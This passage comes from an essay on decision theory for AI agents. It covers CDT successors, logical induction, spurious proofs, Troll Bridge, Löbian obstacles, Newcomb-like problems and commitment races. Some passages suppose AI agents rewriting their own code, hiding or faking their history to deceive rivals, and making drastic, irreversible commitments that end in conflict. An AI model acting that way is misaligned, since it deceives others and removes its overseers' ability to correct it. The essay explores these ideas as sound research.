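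Yudkowsky agreed that a CDT agent might be acceptable as a first powerful AI with a limited job, such as preventing the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world. The agent would have to think only about things near it in space, time and probability. It also could not be generally superhuman or free to rewrite itself. Without those limits, he said, an agent with a logical decision theory could "take all of a CDT agent's marbles".

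His example was the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal and knows that its rival will reject any offer below $9.99. A cent is better than nothing, so the CDT agent offers $9.99 and keeps one cent. A rival that can predict this has good reason to reject anything less.

Cohen asked why a CDT agent couldn't solve this problem by replacing itself with an unexploitable agent before any rival existed. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would expect the future rival to ignore the attempt. The rival would work out from the CDT agent's algorithm that the agent builds successors that give in, and would insist on $9.99 from them too. The CDT agent sees no connection between its choice of successor and what the rival will conclude by simulating it, so it treats the rival's demand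 as fixed and builds a successor that accepts the penny.

This works only if the rival responds to the original CDT agent and ignores the successor it meets. If the rival examined the successor and offered fair terms to agents that refuse unfair ones, the original agent would have a causal reason to build a successor that refuses. Yudkowsky's case therefore has the same structure as Retro Blackmail, with a bargaining rival in place of the researcher.

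Cohen objected that no rival could say which agents count as a CDT agent's "sons". If the category includes everything created after the first CDT agent, it includes every future AI, because some human beings have been causal decision theorists. He asked whether an AI with a good decision theory would get one cent because its human creator had an ancestor who believed in CDT. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, about as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen thought it could be almost anything, because a CDT agent would build whatever kind of agent the rival would treat fairly, if it could.

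Defenders of CDT can turn this into a dilemma. If rivals exploit everything that descends from a causal decision theorist, no choice of code can protect an AI built by humans. If they spare some kinds of agent, a CDT agent will build one of those. This argument works well against a rival that cares about ancestry, but less well against one that only predicts who will give in. Such a rival spares agents that would refuse it even when its demands are based on old code, and a CDT parent would not build an agent like that because it sees this kind of refusal as a pure loss.

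Linda Linsefors replied that the rival has to find out the successor's history, and the successor can hide that history, fake a better one, or leave the rival unsure. Hiding evidence has ordinary causal effects, so a CDT agent would see a reason to do it. This reply seems good if the original code was always secret, but weaker if copies have spread, because the successor would need to find and destroy all of them.

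Cohen's last objection was that a first, unbounded superintelligence would prevent any challenger from ever existing. He added that even a more limited AI would count as a success only if it could do the same, and that a better decision theory would then gain it nothing. If one AI does get that far ahead, the rival Yudkowsky describes never appears. The objection doesn't apply to several AIs of similar power that develop side by side, or to agents too far away for anyone to prevent them from arising.

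There is also a positive argument for letting a CDT agent choose its own successor. Its builders want the code that will have the best effects. A CDT agent with their values will look for the same code, and will do so more skilfully if it is smarter than they are. Anyone who trusts its other decisions would seem to have no special reason to distrust this one. The argument's weak point is that the builders can still influence what predictors will find in the original code, while the agent, once it is running, thinks it can't. A blackmailer can also use the original code for as long as a copy exists, even if the agent runs on it for only a minute.

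Yudkowsky thought the builders should understand logical decision theories even if they decided to use CDT, so they would know which limits to place on the agent. He compared them to programmers choosing between two sorting methods. He would trust a programmer who chose the simpler method if they also understood the more complicated one, but not if they chose it because it was the best they could grasp.

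### Do decision theories converge?

Much of the 2026 discussion that followed Tyre's question was about whether a decision theory is more like a belief or more like a goal. People who disagree about whether a coin is biased will usually come to agree if they watch enough tosses, but agents with different goals may not come to agree however much they learn. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to start wanting something else, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips, which is worse by its present standards.

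One participant thought an agent's decision theory was more like its values. On this view, sufficiently intelligent agents would not all arrive at the same decision theory, because CDT agents and EDT agents modify themselves in different ways. Another participant found this very unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The reply was that a CDT agent will turn itself into one that cooperates with copies whose behaviour its rewrite can affect, but not with a twin beyond its causal reach.

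The second participant then proposed a middle position, arguing that beliefs do not always converge either. An agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero will never come to believe it, whatever evidence it sees, so even ideal learners converge only if they start within the same broad class. Decision theories may fall into similar classes. The participant guessed that all the minds people actually build would belong to a single class, but stressed that nobody had studied the question.

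The calculation in Retro Blackmail supports the comparison with values, at least for an agent that applies CDT exactly. Such an agent disagrees with its critics only about which facts its choice controls, and it uses its own view of that to assess every proposed correction. No observation can change its mind, because it already agrees with them about everything else, including how much richer they will be.

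A real AI might not apply its decision theory so consistently. Wei Dai distinguished an agent that reasons *through* its current decision theory from one that thinks about decision theory as a philosopher would. The second kind of agent could read the arguments, find its own procedure unconvincing and drop it, even if the procedure gave no reason to. People sometimes change their minds about Newcomb's problem this way. Soares and Fallenstein's argument that CDT agents would repair themselves only in part does not cover such an agent, and a system that learned to reason from human writing may be closer to it than to the ideal CDT agent.

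But an agent that can change its decision theory by reasoning about it can also end up with a bad one. Dai would ideally like an AI to solve decision theory by doing good philosophy, and he regards bad philosophy as a serious risk. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, asks whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in 2012. He thought it very unreliable to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders couldn't solve, because such questions are hard precisely when "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer".

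Dai's main worry is that an AI would make subtler mistakes than settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT. His example is an AI that weakens its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long. If the other agent knows that the simulation will reveal its decision, it has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.

A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev shows how this could happen even to an agent that uses UDT. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the AI is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The AI simulates the human, sees this, and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the AI gets $1, although the human understands far less. The AI would have been in a stronger position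 if it had not simulated the human.

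## Reasoning with facts not yet worked out

The AI that simulated its human opponent could work out exactly which number the human would write. Often, though, an agent can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a closed box that has one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated arrangement of ramps, levers and pulleys. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't tell where the ball will come out, and even someone who has the complete plans may not know, because tracing the ball's path would take too long.

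The person with the plans faces *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast it with uncertainty about facts in the world. One can work out a computer's output by thinking alone if it depends on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, but not if it depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen.

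### Why probability theory leaves this out

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of π. One of its basic rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

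No program can make its probabilities fully coherent, even if it starts with rough ones and corrects them as it proves theorems. Coherent probabilities amount to a weighting of complete theories, each of which settles every statement as true or false without contradicting itself. Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness implies that no program can generate such a theory once the subject includes ordinary arithmetic. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant explain that if a program simply updates on each theorem it proves, none of the hypotheses it starts with is correct, and its probabilities can swing back and forth forever.

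A limited reasoner also cannot avoid every losing bet. A classic defence of probability theory is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can sell a bet that is certain to lose to anyone who hasn't, so if rationality required avoiding every sure loss, only an omniscient reasoner would be rational.

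The same gap appears when an agent has to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to some extremely remote binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under the textbook theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably beyond any computer. If nobody can do better than guess, the digit is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take the 0.6, but the textbook theory can't justify that choice.

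### Misjudging plans, programs and successors

Soares and Fallenstein think almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty. An agent faces this uncertainty whenever it considers what a plan would lead to, what a piece of software would do or what an observation implies. Mistakes in this reasoning can be very harmful whatever the agent wants. Suppose an agent that manages a power grid wants to keep the lights on and has the full code of every program it considers installing. It installs new control software only when it is at least 99.9% confident that the software won't cause a blackout. If 2% of the programs that pass this test do cause one, the agent will black out the grid at least 20 times as often as it expects.

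A more capable successor is harder to judge than control software. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general has to run a whole war, and nobody can list all its plans in advance. An agent that designs its own replacement faces a similar problem, and a bad mistake could end the influence of its good values.

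These are arguably errors of belief, not faults in the decision procedure. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to reduce them and can measure them, because someone can eventually run the program and compare the result with the agent's estimate.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

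Each day, a slow but reliable theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. The reasoner sets its prices, trying to anticipate what the prover will eventually show, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader may use any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in *polynomial time*). It *exploits* the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit meets the *logical induction criterion* and is called a *logical inductor*.

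The criterion allows the reasoner to lose some bets. For example, a trader who happens to know one digit of π can make money once. But the criterion rules out any efficient method that keeps making money forever, which is enough to force the reasoner to learn.

Suppose two sentences give different outputs for the same program, and the reasoner prices both at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, since the sentences can't both be true. If the reasoner kept pricing such pairs this way, the trader would make at least 20 cents every time. A logical inductor therefore learns to make the two prices add up to no more than about $1, possibly long before anyone has run the program.

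Or suppose it priced "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every large *n*. A trader could sell these shares and pay out on only about one in ten, gaining 40 cents a share on average. If it kept its stakes small enough to survive a run of losses, its winnings could grow without limit. The price has to fall to about 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. They also proved that many other good properties follow from the criterion. The price of each sentence settles down, because otherwise a trader could profit from its endless swings by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices are fully coherent. A logical inductor doesn't become certain of anything that its theorem prover will never prove, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present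 ones. Mathematicians have long judged informally how likely unproven statements are. The 2016 paper gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers for which mathematicians at the time had much evidence but no proof.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so they are of little help to an agent that has to judge one dangerous program tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but it remains a standard reference. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent could judge an unfamiliar program before having any proof of what the program will do.

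Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent how to act. To compare its options, an agent that is a fixed program needs beliefs about what would happen if it gave outputs that it will not give. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) leaves open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such impossible situations.

### Choosing by proof

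UDT and FDT depend on beliefs of exactly this kind, because both ask what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. One way to make that question precise is to look for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an algorithm called *proof-based UDT*. The agent has a description of its own program, A, and of its environment, E, which is a larger program that contains the agent and returns an outcome. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it goes through its actions and looks for a proof of

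if A outputs *a*, then E returns *o*

where *a* is the action and *o* the outcome. The proof must use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. The agent takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds none for any outcome, it takes the action that comes first in the alphabet.

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent's best outcome is 3, which it would get by defecting while the copy cooperates. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the copy always does what the agent does. It then tries 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told which part of the environment is the copy, because a proof about the outcome would have to take the copy's behaviour into account, even if the copy were written in a different programming language.

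Soares and Fallenstein intend this as a definition of the best action, not as a practical method. The agent would need an oracle to tell it whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer could do in general. The agent also can't weigh risks, since it considers only outcomes that follow for certain.

A more serious problem is that in formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. Anyone who has proved that a program won't take some action can therefore prove that the action would lead to anything at all. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of *const Low*, a program that always outputs Low, in an environment where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. Suppose someone uses proof-based UDT to find the best action available to this program, and the algorithm considers Med before High. It can prove that the program won't output Med, so it can also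 prove that if the program outputs Med, the program gets 3. It therefore picks Med. An AI that reviewed other systems' code this way could give bad advice about a program it understood completely.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can make a similar mistake about itself. In the *five-and-ten problem*, it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* gives short programs for both the agent and its universe. The universe pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

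if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*

where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

The design looks safe, because the agent will take the wrong bill only if it proves that the wrong bill is better. Yet if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The sentence that misleads it, P, is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason about its own program as follows:

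1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. My search will find it, and since 5 is more than 0, I will take the $5.
3. The universe will pay me $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I will not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

So far, the agent has shown only that P *would* be true if it were provable. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system such as Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P (*Löb's theorem*). So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

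Löb's theorem is surprising because its assumption, "if P is provable, then P is true", sounds like ordinary confidence in one's own proofs. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". (Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two it can prove P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L. Since L is provable, P follows.

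The agent has made no logical error, and everything it proved is true. Even the sentence about the $10 is true, because the agent never takes the $10. Yet the agent wants money and has the complete code of a universe that would give it $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof a *spurious proof*, and use *spurious counterfactual* for the broader problem of an agent wrongly rejecting an option in this way. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent found the proof by thinking, and it can't learn from experience because it never takes the $10.

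An agent can fail in this way even if its program doesn't favour the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about what both bills would pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the bill that pays more according to the first one it finds. This agent gets the $10, since it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But suppose the universe is replaced by a long, convoluted program that pays the same amounts. A genuine proof now has to work through all that code, while the spurious proof gets hardly any longer, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

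Proof-based UDT gets the $10 because it looks for the best outcome first. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, and so it would have reason to take it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used this to show that proof-based UDT, when it evaluates itself, gets the best outcome it can prove is available. Other designs use a *chicken rule* for the same purpose: if the agent ever proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action immediately. As long as its logic is consistent, such an agent can never prove what it will do, so it never gets the false "if" that a spurious proof relies on.

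### Doubt and experiment

Real agents are arguably never certain what they will do, since their hardware might fail. This lets them calculate an expected value for every option, but the values can be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, worth 5, and would take the right path, worth 10, only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The damage is worth −20. The agent's expected value given that it goes right is 10 − 20 = −10, so it goes left. If this calculation is why it always goes left, then its belief that only a damaged agent would go right is true only because undamaged agents act on that belief. Soares and Fallenstein use a case like this against EDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, adding that the agent would pay a significant sum to be reset if it noticed itself taking the better option.

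An agent can experiment instead of waiting for accidents. In *epsilon-exploration*, it takes a random action with some small probability, at moments it can't predict. Over many similar choices, it will sometimes pick up the $10 and discover that doing so is worth $10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how spurious counterfactuals return when an agent acts on a logical inductor's probabilities. A trader's bets can make the $10 bill look worthless. The agent then leaves the bill alone, so the bets are never tested, and the trader keeps its money and can do the same thing the next day. Traders lose money only on wrong bets about what actually happens, so the market doesn't correct mistakes about what would have happened. The agent needs to explore at random, sometimes taking the bill, so that some of these bets are settled.

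Oesterheld and colleagues base a theory of choice on this kind of testing. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis predicted.

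Oesterheld and colleagues apply their theory to an offer that textbook decision theory can't handle. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would switch to the second, expecting 1, but an agent that knew it would choose the second would switch back, since the second would then pay 0. So no logically omniscient agent can choose optimally. The agent in their theory tries the second option from time to time, gets nothing, and learns to take the 0.5.

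An agent that needs many trials to become reliable can do a lot of damage first, and it can't safely test a plan that might kill everyone. It can also learn the wrong lesson from its experiments. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random, one-off theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But if the agent concluded that stealing was worthwhile and made it a habit, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire someone else.

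### Troll Bridge

In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, the chicken rule and random exploration also cause problems. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays off. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, a crossing counts as dumb if the agent's logic, Peano Arithmetic, is inconsistent and can therefore prove anything. Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe.

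The agent proves what it can about the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. It can reason like this:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gets me −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that it gets me something better, namely 0 or 10.
3. I have then proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so my logic is inconsistent.
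4. The troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
5. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing gets me −10, crossing does get me −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove outright that crossing gets it −10, and it doesn't cross.

An agent that acts only on proof has some excuse for this. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. Even so, the agent ought to be unsure whether the bridge would explode, rather than certain that it would.

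The problem remains in a version with probabilities, where the agent weighs risks. This agent has a chicken rule that makes it take any action to which it gives probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gets it −10. It would then cross only because of the chicken rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed get it −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain of disaster. It would refuse to cross however small the loss from an explosion. With a loss of only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone less than about 99.99999% sure of an explosion.

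Experience doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Demski describes a repeated version in which the agent explores at random and uses a logical inductor, and the troll also punishes random crossings. He reports, without giving the proof, that such an agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the argument above and stop crossing. Testers watching its earlier crossings would have had no warning of this change.

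One reader found the agent's reasoning sane, at least when it acts only on proof. Demski replied with a comparison to chess. A player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a fool would make it and that a fool would go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is foolish.

If Demski is right, agents with something like the chicken rule fail at the bridge, but agents without it are misled by spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which are much more common. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presented an earlier, purely mathematical form of the problem, directed against the idea that the length of a proof can show which consequences of an impossible supposition are the real ones.

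Demski later suggested, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), that theorists have looked too hard for one correct way to evaluate logical counterfactuals. Beliefs about what would happen could instead be subjective, like ordinary probabilities, and constrained only by a few rules of coherence. The agent could then prove that crossing leads to disaster and still expect crossing to go well. The proof would no longer guarantee that it stays off the bridge, so the argument would fail at that step. But a very wide range of such beliefs would count as acceptable, and it isn't obvious what would rule out an agent that expects nothing from taking a $10 bill.

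### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to approve a smarter successor. The agent can't check everything the successor would do without being just as smart itself. Soares and Fallenstein say the natural alternative is to argue that the successor reasons as the agent does, and that the agent's own reasoning is sound. But if an agent could prove "if I can prove it, it is true" for every statement, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every statement, including the false ones. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can prove the soundness of a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation would be weaker than the last. An agent that instead assumes, without grounds, that its future self will do a job can put the job off forever. Real agents may not rely on formal logic, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that many of these obstacles carry over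 to early probabilistic logics. Logical inductors make some progress, since they learn to trust their own future beliefs, but this doesn't cover trust in a smarter machine of a different design. Even a reflectively stable agent, which has no wish to change its decision procedure, might be unable to justify building anything more capable than itself.

### Agents that don't search for proofs

The agents in these examples choose by searching for proofs about their own source code, but trained neural networks don't choose that way. A language model can write a formal proof when asked, but it doesn't need one before it picks up a $10 bill. Demski says that an ordinary agent trained by trial and error is not an example of Troll Bridge. Such an agent may learn to avoid the bridge if the troll punishes its experiments, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it will cross every time. He doesn't claim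 that such cases are common, and they are not high on his list of concerns.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use the deconfusion argument to answer critics who find these agents irrelevant. The argument treats such puzzles as signs of confusion about what choosing involves. They are concerned that the obvious ways of formalising a choice go wrong even when everything about the world is known. They don't forecast that intelligent machines will get into trouble by deducing their own actions.

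They also observe that people have no trouble taking the $10, so human decision-making must involve something that theorists don't yet understand. But this observation also supports their critics, because people acquired the ability without any theory of logical counterfactuals, and a neural network might acquire it the same way through training. If so, a theory would be most useful for predicting when the ability will fail.

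Critics might also doubt that any real agent could search for long enough to find a Löbian proof, since Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited memory and processing speed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify a theory of programs that read each other's code and search for proofs up to a fixed length. Some of its theorems are conditional on the answer to an open question about how long certain proofs have to be.

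Limited resources therefore don't rule out Löbian reasoning, but nobody knows how much computing it takes. Suppose an agent has a proof of *k* symbols that P is true if it is provable. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the agent might need to prove P. If the number is astronomically large, no real agent will ever come across such a proof. If it is modest, spurious proofs could cause problems for any system that relies heavily on formal proof, but programs could also use Löb's theorem to prove that they will cooperate with each other.

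Trained networks have more in common with agents that *predict* their own actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of such agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They suggest these agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents, because the large networks behind current agents also predict actions and observations together. The most general version of the theory uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The device answers at random when any fixed answer would make itself false. This avoids self-reference paradoxes, but agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited computing power, so the theory does not solve logical uncertainty.

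Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's starting hypotheses include the truth, it comes close to making the best choices *according to its own beliefs*. Its predictions of what happens become accurate, but that alone doesn't correct its beliefs about options it never takes. An agent could therefore settle on the $5 because it expects nothing good from the $10, even without a spurious proof. In a trained system, this seems a more likely form of the problem than one involving Löb's theorem. For example, a network might avoid a good action because agents in its training data took that action only when something had already gone wrong. Developers can look for such mistakes by making the system try the options it neglects, but only where failure would be harmless.

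## Copies, predictors and distant agents

Copies and predictors can cause problems even for an AI that does not search for proofs. These problems depend on what others know about the AI, and people can copy and run a trained network as easily as any other program. The argument's third premise is that a powerful AI would face such situations, and its fifth is that some of the resulting errors would be vast and irreversible.

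### Would an AI meet these situations?

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Its developers, or anyone who has stolen or downloaded its weights, can present the model with a made-up version of a decision before it faces the real one. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games in which one player can pay a fee to simulate the other and learn what it will do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) recommends studying the foundations of decision theory in the context of AI agents, which may be completely transparent to each other.

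Soares argues in *newcomblike problems are the norm* that people face Newcomblike problems all the time. They reveal how they make decisions through expressions and tones of voice that they don't fully control, and others act on what they notice. In his example, job candidates who will be bold in the interview look confident on arrival, and those who will be timid look shy. Candidates who look confident get the job, worth $100,000. Those who look shy don't, and if they then act boldly the interviewer laughs at them, which costs them $10. Once the interview begins, a CDT agent treats the first impression as fixed. It reasons that being timid can't lose it the job and might save it $10, so it is timid. Because it was always going to reason this way, it looked shy on arrival and doesn't get the job.

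DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that the candidate's case is a Newcomb-like problem. Resolving beforehand to be bold *causes* the candidate to look confident, so CDT recommends making the resolution. A candidate who didn't make it can't change the first impression by acting boldly later. DiGiovanni also applies Eells's argument, made in defence of EDT in the smoking lesion problem, that people who know their own inclinations already have most of the evidence their act would give them. A reader of Soares's post added that the signal must be one that would have been different if the agent had been disposed to choose differently. Correlation with the agent's choice isn't enough, the reader argued, because the smoking lesion is also correlated with the choice.

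Philosophers have also looked for real examples and found few. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic. Schwarz replies in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that Newcomb's own problem isn't so far-fetched, because an agent faces it as soon as it *believes* that someone has predicted its choice. If so, a swindler who can't predict an AI might still exploit it by convincing it that he can. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues that the puzzle cases are rare, and that people can often handle them by changing another part of the problem's description, without deciding which theory is right.

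Soares and Fallenstein answer the complaint that people seldom meet their own copies by saying that a 90% match is enough. They also say that they want a general definition of the best decision, and that extreme cases help test a definition whether or not they occur. This second answer is fair, but it doesn't support the premise that an AI would meet such cases.

Even exact copies of an AI may make different choices, because they receive different inputs. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* suggests avoiding this in a game between a red player and a green player by making the program red-green colour-blind. Copies of a real model serve different customers and read different documents, and their answers are often partly random. If two copies make the same choice less than 75% of the time, even an EDT agent should defect in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

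*notes on can you control the past* responds to the worry that such correlations are weak. A predictor may have no idea what someone will draw on a blank sheet of paper and still know whether they would take one box, because a simple, abstract choice depends on much less about the person. Similarly, two copies of a model might write very different emails and still make the same choice about whether to pay a blackmailer. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how closely pairs of language models agree, using a set of questions about decision theory.

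Reading an AI's code is harder than running it. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), agents that can read each other's code could in theory build trust and waste less, but nobody has yet found a practical use for this. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) contains theorems about programs that read each other's code before they play. The outcome of even a single game between two fully specified programs can surprise their designers.

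Agents that can read each other's code do not always face a Newcomb-like problem. DiGiovanni points out that a CDT agent can submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for it, and that this program can cooperate if the other player's program is identical and defect otherwise. If both players do this, both cooperate, and each program responds to the other's code by ordinary cause and effect. AI systems might therefore be able to resolve many conflicts through reliable conditional promises made early enough, without a new decision theory.

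The premise is most likely to hold when someone can run the AI on the same decision it will face, as its developers or a thief with its weights could. Neal doesn't assume that his advice to people about Newcomb's problem is also right for an AI. He thinks the answer for an AI may depend on unsolved questions, such as whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, are two conscious beings or one.

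### When the better predictor gets less

An AI can also do worse because it is the one that predicts. In Slepnev's number game, two players each write a number, and they get what they wrote only if the numbers add up to 10 or less. The human wrote 9, and the AI, which had simulated the human, wrote 1.

The best reply to any number *n* is 10 − *n*. Eleven pairs of numbers add up to exactly 10, and in each pair neither player could gain by changing their own number alone. The rules give no reason to prefer one of these pairs over another. The human gets $9 because the AI's number depends on the human's, while the human's number depends only on a rumour that the AI is good at predicting people. Soares and Fallenstein call the human's ignorance a kind of "epistemic high ground", which gives the human the advantage of moving first even though both players write at the same time.

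The AI could decide to write 5 whatever the human does, but that helps only if the human finds out.

| What the AI does | What the human does | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the human and adapts | Knows this and writes 9 | $9 | $1 |
| Writes 5 regardless | Knows this and writes 5 | $5 | $5 |
| Writes 5 regardless | Expects it to adapt and writes 9 | $0 | $0 |

Once the AI has seen the 9, it can get something only by writing 1. If it made a mistake, that mistake was becoming an agent that others could expect to adapt.

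### Commitment races

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the general problem the *commitment race*. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it and can still swerve, so each driver wants to do it first.

An agent moves first in this sense if it commits itself before it learns what the other will do, regardless of which one acts earlier in time. It can learn this just by thinking, so an AI that works out the demands of a rival nobody has built yet before committing itself has in effect moved second. An agent that expects to bargain therefore has a reason to commit early, when it knows least about the consequences.

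People face the same temptation but can rarely act on it. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't have gone through with it. An AI, however, could make a drastic commitment permanent by changing its code, and might be able to prove to others that it had done so. If the stakes were high enough, it might not care whether the commitment damaged its reputation.

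The worst result comes when both sides commit. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. Suppose they are dividing something so that if A gets *x*, where *x* is at most 10, then B gets 10 − *x*/2. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Economists have two well-known accounts of a fair bargain:

- The *Nash solution* makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. A gets 10 and B gets 5, for a product of 50.
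- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Either side could have got 10, so each gets about 6.7.

If AI A punishes anyone who offers it less than the Nash solution, and AI B punishes anyone who offers it less than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, no division satisfies both. They go to war even though neither is greedy by its own standard.

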